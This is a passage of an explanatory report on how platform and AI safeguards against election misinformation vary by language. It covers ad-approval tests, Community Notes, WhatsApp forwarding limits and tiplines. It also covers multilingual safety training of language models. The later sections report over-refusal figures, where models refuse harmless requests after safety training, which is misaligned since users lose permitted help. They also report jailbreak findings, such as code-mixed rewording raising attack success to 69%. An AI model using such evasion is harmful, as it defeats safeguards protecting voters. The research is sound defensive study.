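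Global Witness submitted those ten advertisements again in October. Facebook again approved five, but not the same five. Whether an advertisement is approved therefore depends partly on luck, and repeated attempts improve the odds. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance, at least one of three will succeed about 88% of the time. Ekō found the same weakness in India, where Facebook rejected an advertisement calling for the burning of Muslim places of worship, then approved a version with a few words or the image changed. The testers made such changes in minutes, and Facebook approved the new versions in under 12 hours.

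Amnesty International repeated the exercise before Brazil's October 2026 election with 14 false advertisements, including one that called for a military revolution and told people not to vote, and one neutral advertisement. Facebook approved eight of the false ones (57%), close to the 40% to 50% it approved in late 2022, though the two tests used different texts. It held the other six and the neutral one because they looked political and the account had not confirmed its owner's identity.

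None of the rejection notices mentioned false information. The identity rule covers every election advertisement, so the eight that were approved got past two checks, one on the advertiser and one on the content. It is unclear how many of the other six would have been approved if they had come from a verified account. A real campaign would usually have one, so tests like this could underestimate how much a determined party can get approved.

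Amnesty International asks Meta to provide enough moderation staff and tools for Brazilian Portuguese. That may be good advice, but the test had no English versions for comparison, so it doesn't show that language was the problem.

### Would later checks have caught the advertisements?

The platforms' main objection is that approval is only the first step. Google said the advertisements in the Indian test had passed "an initial technical check" and that it could still have blocked them. After a 2024 American test, TikTok told reporters that it had wrongly approved four advertisements in the first stage of moderation but never ran them (Fortune, 2024). Meta says it can review an advertisement several times, including after it goes live.

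The objection is partly fair. The testers withdraw every advertisement before it runs, so they can't measure any later checks, and a 100% approval rate doesn't mean that voters would have seen every advertisement. Global Witness replies that an advertisement can go live within hours of submission and do harm before anyone reviews it again. A few hours would be enough for an advertisement with a false polling date to do harm on the eve of a vote.

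Better evidence comes from advertisements that real customers paid for. NetLab, a research laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, searched Meta's public advertising library for advertisements about Brazil's electoral system. Of 160 that ran between 26 June and 31 July 2022, 27 (17%) attacked the system. On 16 August, Meta announced a ban on advertisements questioning the election's legitimacy. In the following two weeks, NetLab found another 14 advertisements attacking the system, about a tenth of those on the subject. After rioters attacked government buildings in Brasília in January 2023, it found 185 advertisements that contested the result, attacked the electoral process or encouraged anti-democratic demonstrations.

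These advertisements had all run, so no check stopped them in time. NetLab can't say how many others Meta blocked, so the overall success rate of the later checks is unknown. Similar failures occur in Europe. Tech Policy Press reports that Cypriot researchers searched the advertising libraries of Meta, Google and TikTok for the names of candidates and parties in Cyprus's 2026 election. They found that the platforms were still selling election advertising after banning it. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) describes systemic failures over political advertising in Hungary's election that April.

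Meta also objects that the samples are small. They are large enough for the main finding. If Facebook's review let through 74% of blatant violations, it would approve ten out of ten only about one time in 20, so the true rate in the first Brazilian test was probably higher. But ten advertisements per language are far too few to compare two languages. Global Witness says it can't submit many more because that would take a large number of accounts, which Meta doesn't allow.

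### Where platforms announce election measures

The platforms' own election plans differ by country, as we would expect if country matters more than language. Mozilla (2024) published a review by the researcher Odanga Madung of more than 200 announcements by Meta, TikTok, YouTube and X, covering 27 countries from 2016 to 2023. Of 197 measures aimed at particular places, at least 62% applied only to the United States or Europe, leaving at most 75 for everywhere else.

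The measures also differed in kind. In the United States and Europe, they mostly concerned political advertising, such as bans and pauses before a vote. Elsewhere they mostly concerned content moderation, which depends on the staff and filters that are weakest in many of these countries. *Meta outlines political ad restrictions* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Meta would again limit campaign advertising in the week before the US midterms.

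Madung found that Meta's announcements for Kenya, Nigeria and Ethiopia were so alike that they seemed to come from one template. TikTok's 2022 policy for Brazil covered voting by post, which Brazil doesn't have. The policy was apparently a translation of the American one. In Liberia in 2023, Meta relied on fact-checkers from outside the country, who missed local context.

Counting announcements is a crude measure because a short literacy campaign counts as much as a ban on political advertising, and companies may not enforce what they announce. Few of the announcements mentioned money. Madung attributes the imbalance to self-interest and fear of regulators, which is plausible given what former staff have said about budgets, but the count alone can't establish a motive.

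### Community Notes in South Asian languages

Some platforms now ask users to correct false posts. On X, volunteers write short Community Notes that add context to a post, and other volunteers rate them. A note becomes public only if enough raters find it helpful and those raters include people who usually disagree with one another. This second condition, the bridging test, is meant to stop one political camp from publishing notes just because it has more raters.

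The requirement that raters from different camps agree also makes it harder for notes in small languages to appear. If five people rate a note in Nepali and all support the same party, the note stays hidden until someone from another camp agrees, even if it is accurate and all five approve of it. English notes usually have plenty of raters from different camps.

The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *X's Community Notes and the South Asian Misinformation Crisis* (2025) found that 1,737 of 1.85 million notes, or 0.094%, were in South Asian languages. South Asia has about 4.9% of X's monthly users, a share roughly 50 times as large. The comparison is somewhat unfair because many South Asians post in English, and the notes they write in English don't count towards the 0.094%. X also didn't let people in India write notes until shortly before the 2024 election, while the 1.85 million include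 earlier notes from other countries. Neither factor comes close to explaining the fiftyfold difference.

The number of these notes that readers ever see is less certain. According to the report, under 40% pass both conditions, compared with about 65% for English. But Bassett (2025), in *How X’s Community Notes Leave South Asians Disproportionately Exposed to Misinformation*, counts 1,608 notes in total, of which only 37 (2.3%) have ever appeared in public. That is incompatible with a pass rate near 40% if every note that passes is published. Bassett, who directs research at the same centre, applies the 40% to the bridging test alone, so the figures may refer to different stages. Neither percentage can safely be quoted as the publication rate.

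Bassett blames a shortage of raters more than poor notes, because raters called the South Asian notes helpful about as often as English ones. In July 2025, X began a trial that lets chatbots draft notes, but more drafts will not help much if too few people can rate them.

Elections make the shortage worse. In most weeks, volunteers wrote fewer than ten notes in each South Asian language. Around a national or state vote, the number rose 10- to 20-fold for two or three weeks, then fell back. People evidently want to correct election claims in Hindi or Tamil, but the notes pile up when raters are most overstretched. Even successful notes often appear late. Research on X found an average delay of 15 hours, by which time a post has usually reached 80% of its audience (Jahangir, 2026, *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*).

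In 2025 Meta replaced its American fact-checkers with a system similar to X's, which it plans to extend worldwide. The Trusted Information Alliance (TIA, 2025) cited the 0.094% figure when it argued to the Oversight Board against the change in India. In March 2026 the Board gave Meta non-binding advice to exclude countries heading into major elections from the expansion or treat them with great caution, and to be extremely careful where languages are complex or society is divided along several lines.

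Meta published about 900 notes in the first six months of the American programme. Over a similar period, it put fact-checking labels on roughly 35 million Facebook posts in the EU. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, though critics cite them together, because a platform can apply one fact-check to thousands of copies of a claim. A fact-checker's label can also reduce a post's reach, while Meta told the Board that a note doesn't affect a post's distribution or the money it earns.

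### Journalism that platforms deleted in Myanmar

In an early Global Witness test in Myanmar, Facebook approved all eight Burmese-language advertisements inciting violence against the Rohingya, a persecuted Muslim minority. Meta told the Associated Press in 2022 that it had built a team of Burmese speakers and invested in Burmese-language technology. Yet around the military's 2025–26 elections, 30% of the 44 independent outlets that Human Rights Myanmar surveyed had material removed under hate-speech rules, often for reporting on minorities such as the Rohingya or on discriminatory speeches by the military.

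Language was probably a secondary cause of the deletions overall. Far more outlets lost photographs (76%) or videos (59%) than plain text (20%). The most common reason was violence, with 68% of outlets losing news about it, including footage of the aftermath of military attacks. One editor said platforms had removed pictures of partly clothed refugee children. An image filter could make these mistakes with a photograph from any country. However, the survey counts outlets that lost at least one item of a given kind, and outlets may post many more pictures than text-only items.

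Other deletions had even less to do with the Burmese language. Platforms deleted news about military officials from 27% of the outlets, treating it as impersonation. Another 30% lost material over copyright, and some of these outlets said military supporters had falsely claimed to own their pictures or videos. Moderators fluent in Burmese might not spot a false copyright claim.

Language matters more when a platform has to decide whether to make an exception. YouTube allows graphic footage if the publisher adds enough journalistic context, such as the date, the place and a condemnation of the violence. Meta can leave up a post that breaks its rules if the public interest outweighs the harm. A Burmese outlet would normally give that context in a Burmese caption or voice-over. If the filter judges only the picture, or nobody reads the caption properly, the exception doesn't help. Human Rights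 Myanmar doesn't test this explanation, but it recommends local reviewers who understand the country's languages and politics. Even in English, filters mistake reports of hatred for hatred itself, so improving how platforms handle Burmese would not solve the problem on its own.

The outlets had little chance to explain the context after a deletion. Three-quarters received only generic notices that gave no reason. Most appealed (88%), and 82% called the process entirely useless. About a fifth thought wrongful deletions had increased during the election, while the rest saw no improvement. One editor said that even when a platform restored a story, it was no longer news.

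## Encrypted messaging, where platforms cannot read the content

Filters, moderators and volunteer note-writers can judge only what they can read. Meta can't read personal messages in any language on WhatsApp, which more than two billion people use. Several of WhatsApp's safeguards therefore don't depend on content, so they work the same way in Hausa as in English. Language matters again once somebody reports a message or sends it to a fact-checker.

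### What encryption leaves the company able to do

WhatsApp's servers pass on messages only in encrypted form, but they still handle phone numbers, internet addresses and the timing of messages. WhatsApp's *Stopping Abuse* (2019) describes how the company uses this information to find abusive accounts.

WhatsApp immediately bans an account that tries to send 100 messages in 15 seconds five minutes after registering, because it is almost certainly automated. The app also shows when someone is typing, and an account that keeps sending messages without triggering that signal is probably automated too. In early 2019, WhatsApp was banning more than two million accounts a month, over 75% of them without a recent user complaint. In 2024, it told Mozilla that it was banning more than eight million a month.

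These bans remove bulk senders, but a false polling date can spread without them. About 90% of WhatsApp messages in 2019 went from one person to another, and most groups had fewer than ten members. Someone who manually forwards the false Twi notice to relatives looks like any other user.

A WhatsApp user can show the company a message by reporting it. The report includes the last five messages from the sender or group, according to WhatsApp's *How to block and report someone*. On Messenger, another Meta app, the company reviews up to 30 recent messages, according to Meta's *Report a message or conversation on Messenger*. Reporting doesn't break the encryption, because the recipient's phone has already decoded the text. But as with a public post, a program or a person still has to understand the language of the message, such as Twi.

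WhatsApp also guards against people who organise false reports to get an opponent banned. It gives more weight to a report about the first message from an unknown number. This is sensible, but it does little about rumours from relatives.

| Safeguard | What it works from | Does language matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Account bans for bulk sending | Registration details, sending speed, typing signals | No |
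| Forwarding limits | How often people have forwarded a message | No |
| "Forwarded many times" label | The same count | Only for the wording, which comes with a double arrow |
| User reports | The last few messages | Yes |
| Web search button on viral messages | The message and whatever the search finds | Yes |
| Tiplines | Whatever a user sends to fact-checkers | Yes, especially for speech |

### Forwarding limits

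In 2019 WhatsApp limited forwarding to five chats at once, and it says forwarded messages fell by over 25%. In 2020 it set a limit of one chat at a time for messages that had already been through at least five forwards, and the number of these messages fell by over 70%. Since May 2022, users have been able to send any forwarded message on to only one group at a time.

These rules slow people down but don't cap the total number of times a message can be forwarded. A determined user can forward the same message repeatedly, or paste the text into a new message, which has no forwarding history. The limits also affect harmless messages, and WhatsApp acknowledged when it announced the one-chat rule that many people forward helpful information and jokes. The company's percentages cover forwards of every kind, and because it can't read the messages, it can't know whether false ones fell by 70%, or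 by much more or less.

*Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (Melo, Vieira et al., 2019) tests forwarding limits with a model from epidemiology. The researchers joined 414 public political discussion groups in Brazil, 5,839 in India and 217 in Indonesia, and mapped which groups had members in common. In the simulation, one random user posts a false claim, and each person who sees it has some chance of forwarding it to at most 5, 20 or 256 groups, depending on the limit being tested.

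Low limits slowed the spread at least tenfold compared with a limit of 256, and in some cases about a hundredfold. A claim that people were keen to share still reached the whole network eventually. The researchers then kept the limit at five and added delays taken from how real images had moved through the groups. In India, the claim could reach 60% of users within 200 minutes. In Brazil it reached about half in two days, and in Indonesia it took more than two weeks to reach 80%.

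A delay helps more against a false polling date than against most rumours, because the claim is useless after the vote. A two-week delay would be enough to defeat it, but a three-hour delay would not. The Indian speed probably overstates how fast claims spread in ordinary conversation, since the Indian groups contained many automated, spam-like posts. The model also covers only public groups, where strangers mix and claims travel fast, and it predates the stricter limits of 2020 and 2022.

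Mozilla asked WhatsApp to add a "pause and reflect" step to forwarding during elections. WhatsApp refused, arguing that the step would mostly hinder harmless messages, that a national limit would miss voters abroad, and that more than 60 countries were voting that year. Mozilla accepted that these were real difficulties but thought a company of WhatsApp's size could overcome them. It also pointed out that outsiders can't judge whether the existing limits are enough without knowing how WhatsApp measures success.

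### How researchers see into closed groups

Researchers can collect plenty of data by joining public groups through open invitation links, but these groups are larger and more political than a family chat. To reach private groups, researchers ask members to donate their messages through tools such as *WhatsApp Explorer* (2024). Tiplines are another source, but people send them messages they already doubt, so tipline data can't show how common false claims are. *Analyzing Misinformation Claims During the 2022 Brazilian General Election* (2024), which used tipline data, acknowledges that encryption makes a representative sample impossible.

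*Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues, 2024) provides the best comparison of private groups. Volunteers in three countries donated messages that WhatsApp had labelled "forwarded many times". The donation tool removed names, blurred faces and left out groups with fewer than six members. Local coders then checked the claims.

| | India | Indonesia | Colombia |
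|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 31 Hindu men from one village | 74 university students | 75 adults, probably more educated and left-leaning than average |
| Collected | June to August 2023 | March to July 2024 | February to August 2024 |
| Viral messages | 604 | 177 | 610 |
| Share containing misinformation | 26% | 30.5% | 10.5% |
| False messages that fact-checkers had already debunked | 60 of 158 | 17 of 53 | 20 of 64 |

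These shares cover only viral messages, so they don't mean a quarter of what Indians receive on WhatsApp is false. The volunteers also differ too much between countries for a fair ranking. In India, 44% of the false messages were anti-Muslim, while many of the Indonesian ones gave bad health advice, such as a warning that eating chocolate after instant noodles had killed a student.

Nearly half of the misinformation in each country was video, which a text filter couldn't check even without encryption. Group members corrected at most two of the 275 false messages. Fact-checkers had already debunked about a third of them, but the fact-checks weren't reaching the groups.

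### How little of it was made with AI in 2024

Before India's 2024 election, politicians and digital rights groups worried that AI-generated videos would sway voters. *How prevalent is AI misinformation?* (Garimella and Chauchard, 2024), a comment published in Nature two days after the results, drew on roughly two million WhatsApp messages. During the election, Garimella told the news site Context, "Maybe 1% of the content we have seen is AI-generated". Fact-checkers told the same outlet that most fakes were "cheapfakes", made by editing footage or mislabelling real pictures.

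A draft paper by Garimella, in *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, gives more detail on rural India. Garimella examined just over 2,000 viral items, drawn from over a million in more than 1,000 groups, and found very little AI content. If the share was also about 1%, that would be about 20 items. The AI content included deceptive material and political memes, but also erotic videos and inspirational messages.

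The AI content in the draft was mainly images and videos. A false polling notice written by a chatbot would look like any other text, so a count like this would probably miss it. The estimates also can't be used to judge how much AI content circulates now, because image and video generators have improved greatly since 2024.

At the time, though, most of the false pictures and videos in these groups could be made without AI, so a chatbot's refusal to produce a fake could have prevented only a small part of them.

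In India, the Deepfakes Analysis Unit of a fact-checking alliance also ran a WhatsApp tipline just for suspected AI content. Raina (2024), who heads the unit, describes the tipline as a way for the public to check whether content is authentic. Like other tiplines, it collects what people find suspicious, so it is more useful for answering their questions than for measuring how common AI fakes are.

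### What tiplines catch, and how fast

A tipline is only useful if people send it the claims that are spreading. During India's 2019 general election, one tipline received 157,995 messages in four months, about half of them duplicates, according to *Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms* (2021). The published version, *Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms*, compares these messages with content circulating in large public groups.

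The tipline had received 67% of the images shared more than 100 times in those groups, but only 23% of the texts shared that often. About 80% of the most-shared tenth of images reached the tipline before they appeared in the public groups, compared with about half of images overall. Tiplines can therefore give early warning of the biggest visual rumours, probably because those rumours have already passed through many private chats.

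The figure for text may be lower partly because text is harder to match. People reword a text as they pass it on, while an image usually stays the same, so software can recognise it by a short digital fingerprint. The study didn't break down its coverage by language and had no data on how many senders received an answer.

Shahi and Hale (2025), in *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections*, did measure answers by language. They studied 580 text claims that 451 users had sent to a group of Indian fact-checking organisations between March and May 2021:

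| | English | Hindi | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text claims | 271 | 199 | 110 |
| Claims about the election | 35 | 67 | 41 |
| Average days until a fact-check | 2.15 | 2.98 | 3.2 |
| Claims without a verdict | 64% | 74% | 57% |

Telugu speakers waited about a day longer than English speakers but were more likely to get a verdict. Fact-checkers gave no verdict when a claim was out of their scope, too vague or impossible to settle. Some messages that got no verdict, such as a question about the capital of India, weren't claims.

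Subject matter, rather than language, may explain the longer wait in Telugu. More than a third of the Telugu claims concerned the election, compared with 13% of the English ones, and political claims may take longer to check. The averages are also a little uncertain. Shahi and Hale report an overall average of 2.92 days, but the average of the three figures in the table, weighted by the number of claims, is 2.63.

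A larger gap is that the study leaves out the main languages of the places that voted. Most people in Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu, West Bengal and Puducherry speak Assamese, Malayalam, Tamil or Bengali. Shahi and Hale kept only languages with more than 100 fact-checked text claims, and none of these four qualified. The tiplines received claims in Tamil and Bengali, but evidently few ended up in the data. The results therefore don't show how well tiplines served most of the people voting.

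In the public groups that Melo and colleagues monitored, 80% of images circulated for no more than two days, so a fact-check that takes three days would arrive after most had stopped circulating. It is still useful if the claim comes back, because a tipline that has already checked a claim can reply at once.

### Voice notes and dialects

Only 37.6% of the tips in the 2021 study were text. Shahi and Hale didn't analyse the rest, which included images, videos and audio. These formats may matter most to voters who read little or whose language is mainly spoken. *A First Look at COVID-19 Messages on WhatsApp in Pakistan* (2020) describes an earlier study of 20,000 audio messages from 330 public groups, in which recordings with misinformation spread further than other recordings.

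Language matters most in voice notes. A digital fingerprint can identify a doctored photograph in any country, but if one person records a false polling date in Twi and another repeats it in Fante, the recordings share no fingerprint. Either software would have to transcribe both dialects, or a fact-checker who understands the dialect would have to listen to each recording, which takes longer than reading and is hard to do in the week before a vote.

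Software can misidentify the language of even written tips. Shahi and Hale used software to identify the language of each message, then had an expert recheck every low-confidence result and corrected 36 of them by hand. Many Hindi speakers had typed in Latin letters.

### Assistants and bots inside the app

Unlike fact-checkers, a chatbot inside WhatsApp can answer at any hour. For the 2022 election, Brazil's electoral court ran one that let users submit doubtful messages for checking, and WhatsApp promoted it heavily. Between 1 September and 15 November it passed on 223,621 submissions, compared with 49,422 that people sent directly to three fact-checkers' tiplines. Voters will evidently use such a service if they know about it.

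These bots work best when a fact-check already exists and the software only has to recognise the claim. In principle, a fact-check in English could answer a question in Telugu. Shahi and Hale found many of the same concerns in all three languages they studied, and a few people sent claims in more than one. However, they translated everything into English before comparing it, so their study doesn't test whether a bot could match a Telugu message to an English fact-check on its own.

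Safeguards work differently for general assistants such as Meta AI, which Meta has built into WhatsApp. The model has to process a question to answer it, so the company can apply refusals and filters that it can't apply to a chat between friends. Those safeguards have language gaps here too. Ekō tested Meta AI in Brazil in Portuguese, but a test in Hausa or Twi would be more informative about the voters these gaps matter to most, particularly if the testers spoke their questions instead of typing them.

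WhatsApp's web search button lets users look up a viral message, but someone who searches for a rumour in Ga may find only English pages, or nothing.

### Scanning messages on the phone

Some researchers think phones could check messages without giving the company access to them. Reis, Melo and colleagues (2020), in *Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?*, found that people in public WhatsApp groups in Brazil and India kept sharing false images after fact-checkers had debunked them. The researchers proposed storing fingerprints of debunked images on each phone. When an image matched, the phone would warn its owner, and the company would learn nothing about the message.

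The 2019 tipline study suggests that tips from users could supply the list. It estimates that a system covering images and texts could recognise up to 40% of the times potential misinformation is shared in public groups, if fact-checkers chose the right claims and answered quickly. Those conditions are hard to meet, since tiplines took about three days to answer in 2021 and gave no verdict on two-thirds of text claims. Fact-checkers had already debunked about 35% of the false messages among the donated private ones, so even a perfect matching system would have missed the rest.

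The case for such measures is that private messages cause harm. The *Encrypted Messaging and Extreme Speech Policy Report* describes how people in Brazil, India and South Africa use encrypted apps to entrench social hierarchies and make false information seem legitimate. A warning also leaves the user free to send the image.

The main objection is that the same software could be used for other purposes. Users can't tell from a fingerprint whether it matches a fake election notice or a genuine protest poster. A government could order the company to add items to the list, or to have phones report matches instead of just displaying a warning. WhatsApp argues that private communication is itself a form of safety, and in some places a lifeline for journalists and human rights groups.

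The tipline researchers suggest treating the check like antivirus software, with each person choosing a provider and deciding what happens after a match. This answers much of the objection, because nobody could impose a list on all users. It also weakens the safeguard, since the people who most readily believe rumours may be the least likely to install it. The check's value in a low-resource language would depend on fact-checkers who work in that language.

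### Giving up WhatsApp media before an election

Many warnings about weak safeguards are based on the assumption that people who see more false claims will believe more of them and may vote differently as a result. A series of experiments has tested part of this assumption by reducing what people see.

*Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds* (Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with more than 700 WhatsApp users before Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The researchers paid a random group to turn off automatic downloads of videos, images and audio for three weeks and not to open any manually, and checked that they complied. A few days after the vote, the researchers showed participants four true and four false headlines and asked which they had seen before and which they thought were true.

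People without images and video recalled clearly fewer false rumours. CSMaP's *Does Reducing Exposure to Image and Video Content on Messaging Apps*, a summary from the New York University centre behind the study, reports a drop of 0.38 standard deviations. This means the average person without images and video recalled fewer rumours than about 65% of the comparison group. They also recalled less true news, though that drop was smaller.

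On average, however, they were no better at telling true headlines from false ones, and political polarisation did not change. But people who normally received political content on WhatsApp several times a day became better at spotting false rumours, while those who rarely received any became worse. The second group may have lost some of the little real news they had been getting.

An experiment with around 350 people in each group can reliably detect an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations but will often miss a smaller one. If half the drop in exposure had carried over into beliefs, the effect would have been 0.19, so a modest change could have gone unnoticed. In *Deactivation Experiments*, Ventura and Tucker (2025) acknowledge that the study was too small and covered only one country.

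The follow-up covered three elections in 2024, and 653 people in India, 742 in South Africa and 825 in Brazil completed it. Some participants gave up media as before, and others limited themselves to five minutes of WhatsApp a day. Both treatments lasted four weeks, while a control group changed its behaviour for only three days. More than 90% of those who enrolled finished, and *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* (Ventura, 2025) reports no sign that dropouts differed between the groups.

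The results were much the same as in 2022. People saw fewer false rumours, less true news and less uncivil political talk, but they judged headlines no more accurately. Their political attitudes didn't change meaningfully either. They did feel happier and less anxious, and spent more time on offline activities.

### What this means for votes

These experiments cast serious doubt on the claim that weak safeguards swing elections by persuading people. Blocking every video, image and voice note for a month removes far more content than a better Hausa filter would. If that doesn't measurably change what the average person believes, a moderately better filter is unlikely to do so in the same period.

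These studies are weaker evidence about other harms, because they mainly measured how people judged headlines and felt about parties and opponents, not whether they voted. A false polling date can stop people from voting without changing their politics. If it kept a few thousand of one candidate's supporters at home on election day, it could matter in a close race even if the average effect across all voters were close to zero.

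Each participant also changed only their own phone. Their friends and relatives still received the same rumours and could repeat them in conversation, whereas a safeguard that worked for a whole language community would change what everyone saw. A month is also short compared with years of hostile messages about a minority. Because the treatments removed true news along with false, knowing less could have cancelled out any benefit from seeing fewer rumours. VoxDev, which summarises development research, reports evidence from India that social media groups can improve voters' knowledge but may also increase polarisation, so what people receive in these groups does sometimes affect them.

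None of the experiments compared languages, so they can't show whether a Zulu speaker in South Africa, with fewer fact-checks to consult, is easier to mislead than an English speaker. An average over 2,220 people also reveals little about rare but extreme reactions. Garimella and colleagues chose their Indian village partly because the area had a history of mob violence, and a rumour there needs to convince only a small crowd to cause harm.

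## Ways to narrow the gap: data, testing and legal duties

Developers can reduce harmful answers in dozens of languages by training models on cheap, software-generated data, though this training often makes models refuse harmless requests or do worse at maths. Better tests would show which languages still have problems, but most current tests don't reflect how people write in those languages. Legal duties are the least developed remedy. The EU requires large platforms to disclose their moderation staffing by language, but the main international commitment on multilingual testing is voluntary.

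### Safety data from native speakers

A model trained to refuse mainly in English has been given few examples of harmful requests in Hausa, and its training may not cover harms specific to northern Nigeria. Native speakers can write examples of both. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, describe test sets that show this is feasible. 110 Arabic speakers in eight countries contributed 12,000 prompts to one set, and 30 Bengali speakers wrote 3,000 items for another, on subjects such as etiquette during power cuts. Sets written by native speakers can still be unbalanced. About two-thirds of the Arabic contributors, for example, came from Egypt.

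The main cost is people's time. RTP-LX, a toxicity test in 28 languages, paid professionals $19 to $54 an hour to rewrite material for each language. If a prompt took ten minutes, 1,000 prompts would cost about $3,200 to $9,000 per language, which a large AI company could easily afford. At the same rates, a training set the size of the guard model CultureGuard's, with 386,000 examples, would cost $1.2 million to $3.5 million. It therefore makes sense to pay native speakers for tests first and to use some translation for training.

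It is less clear that native-written data also train better models. Lemofouet and colleagues describe LionGuard 2, a filter for Singapore whose developers found that literal translations in the training data made it worse. But Lemofouet and colleagues also cite research in which multilingual filters performed worse in most low-resource languages than translating the text into English before checking it. In Hindi, 40,000 carefully filtered translations trained a model at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones.

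CultureGuard did better than filters trained on plain translations, although native speakers did not write its data either. Its developers used a model to replace American references with local ones, for example changing a Social Security number to India's Aadhaar number, and then machine-translated the result. Adapting and checking translations may therefore provide much of the benefit of data written by native speakers, but it cannot supply examples of harmful language that has no English counterpart, such as the Kenyan use of *madoadoa*.

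Some training makes models less safe. In one experiment that Lemofouet and colleagues review, researchers trained multilingual models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. The success rate of jailbreaks rose by up to 16.6 percentage points because some of those refusals were ambiguous. Another experiment found that teaching a model a new language can weaken its refusals even if all the new text is harmless. A team that adapts an open model to Twi should therefore retest the model's refusals.

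### Templates that avoid translating harmful requests

When developers try to produce safety data automatically, well-trained models often refuse to translate harmful requests. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) avoided these refusals in *How I Aligned Your Model* by removing the dangerous words before translation.

To adapt an English prompt that asks how to make a certain explosive at home, a model replaces the explosive with a placeholder and translates only the template, "How do I make X at home?" It then fills the placeholder in the target language with other dangerous items, with harmless ones such as soap, or with local groups and events where they fit. Other models check the results. The harmless versions teach a model not to refuse a question just because it is worded like a dangerous one.

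Neuwinger and colleagues built training data in 44 languages from 2,500 English prompts and trained several small open models in two stages. Fine-tuning taught each model to imitate good refusals and helpful answers, and preference training then taught it to favour the better of two answers it had written. The first two columns of figures below come from a separate test in 60 languages, and the third comes from a standard set of maths problems.

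| Model and stage | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B, before | 10.3% | 10.3% | 63.3 |
| After fine-tuning | 3.0% | 13.4% | 50.3 |
| After preference training | 1.4% | 6.3% | 51.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B, before | 21.5% | 2.7% | 83.0 |
| After fine-tuning | 4.3% | 28.4% | 75.6 |
| After preference training | 2.9% | 19.8% | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 15.9% | 4.5% | 84.0 |
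| After fine-tuning | 1.7% | 14.1% | 67.9 |
| After preference training | 2.0% | 5.3% | 68.5 |

Harmful answers fell by more than 80% in all three models. Fine-tuning made all of them refuse more harmless requests. Preference training reversed most or all of that rise in Apertus and Llama but not in Olmo, which ended up refusing seven times as many as before. Maths performance also fell sharply. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the general training examples they mixed in partly caused this, so a developer with better examples might avoid some of the loss.

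The refusals of harmless requests are probably less serious than they look in the table, because some may have been reasonable. When native or fluent speakers with safety expertise checked a sample, they agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones.

The training also helped in languages outside the training data, with gains close to those in the languages it included. But Neuwinger and colleagues note that in the study by Krasnodębska and colleagues, refusal training in English alone carried over unevenly to other languages. Developers may not need safety data in every language, but they would still need to test each one to see whether the training carried over.

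### Changing about 3% of a model

For researchers who can't afford to retrain a whole model, Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026), in *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*, gathered several low-cost methods. One of them, Soteria, changes only about 3% of a model's weights. Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025), in *Soteria*, describe how it works:

1. The researchers translate simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, into the target language. They look for the attention heads that matter most to the answers. An attention head is a component that passes information between words. To test one, they scramble the examples in a prompt, restore that head's normal output and measure how much likelier the right answer becomes.
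2. They train a copy of the model on harmful questions and answers.
3. They subtract the original model's weights from the copy's, which shows what the harmful training changed.
4. They subtract a multiple of that difference from the original model, but only in the output weights of the heads they selected.

For each of those weights:

new weight = original weight − λ × (weight in the harmful copy − original weight)

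If a weight is 0.50 in the original and 0.58 in the harmful copy, and λ is 1, the new weight is 0.42. This moves the model in the opposite direction from the harmful training.

The researchers also tested a version that changes one shared set of heads for all 12 languages in the study. These are the shares of harmful prompts that drew unsafe answers in six of them, using the prompts that Deng and colleagues published in 2023:

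| Language | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After | Qwen2 7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 43% | 26% | 35% | 25% |
| Spanish | 37% | 20% | 13% | 11% |
| Hindi | 54% | 22% | 37% | 20% |
| Tamil | 52% | 22% | 47% | 34% |
| Bengali | 34% | 32% | 14% | 11% |
| Telugu | 30% | 16% | 30% | 28% |

The method worked less well where it was most needed. Unsafe answers fell by about half on average in both models across the study's five high-resource languages, but across Tamil, Bengali and Telugu they fell by 40% in Llama and only 20% in Qwen. On a second set of prompts, one small model, Phi 3.5, became less safe in five of the 12 languages, including Thai, where unsafe answers rose from 5% to 16%. The 12 languages included none from sub-Saharan Africa.

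Soteria's rates of unsafe answers may also be too high. Gaikwad's small test found no unsafe answers from the same Llama model to 75 harmful requests in English, compared with 43% in Soteria. The two studies used different prompts, but they also judged the answers differently. Soteria asked GPT-4o to look for any ethical concern, which is much broader than checking whether an answer helps someone do harm.

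The main Soteria results don't include a test of needless refusals. The models' scores on exam-style questions barely changed, but a model can keep those scores and still refuse innocent questions about voting. Miao and colleagues did test for needless refusals with their own method, which trains the connections that English and other languages share when a model refuses. After this training, models refused harmless requests about as often as the original did, so targeted changes don't have to make a model overcautious.

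Soteria needs little computing power, but it requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it to fix a commercial chatbot. It also involves making a harmful copy of the model, which the researchers must then secure or delete.

The review by Banerjee and colleagues also reports that rewriting harmful requests in a mix of languages raised the share that succeeded from about 9% to 69%, apparently because the models paid less attention to the dangerous words. A correction that redirects their attention recovered about 80% of the lost safety, which would still leave a success rate of around 21%. The review also found that when researchers edited a fact inside a model in English, the change often failed to carry over to Hindi, Tamil or Kannada. A developer who corrected a polling date this way could leave Tamil speakers with the old one.

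### What current tests miss

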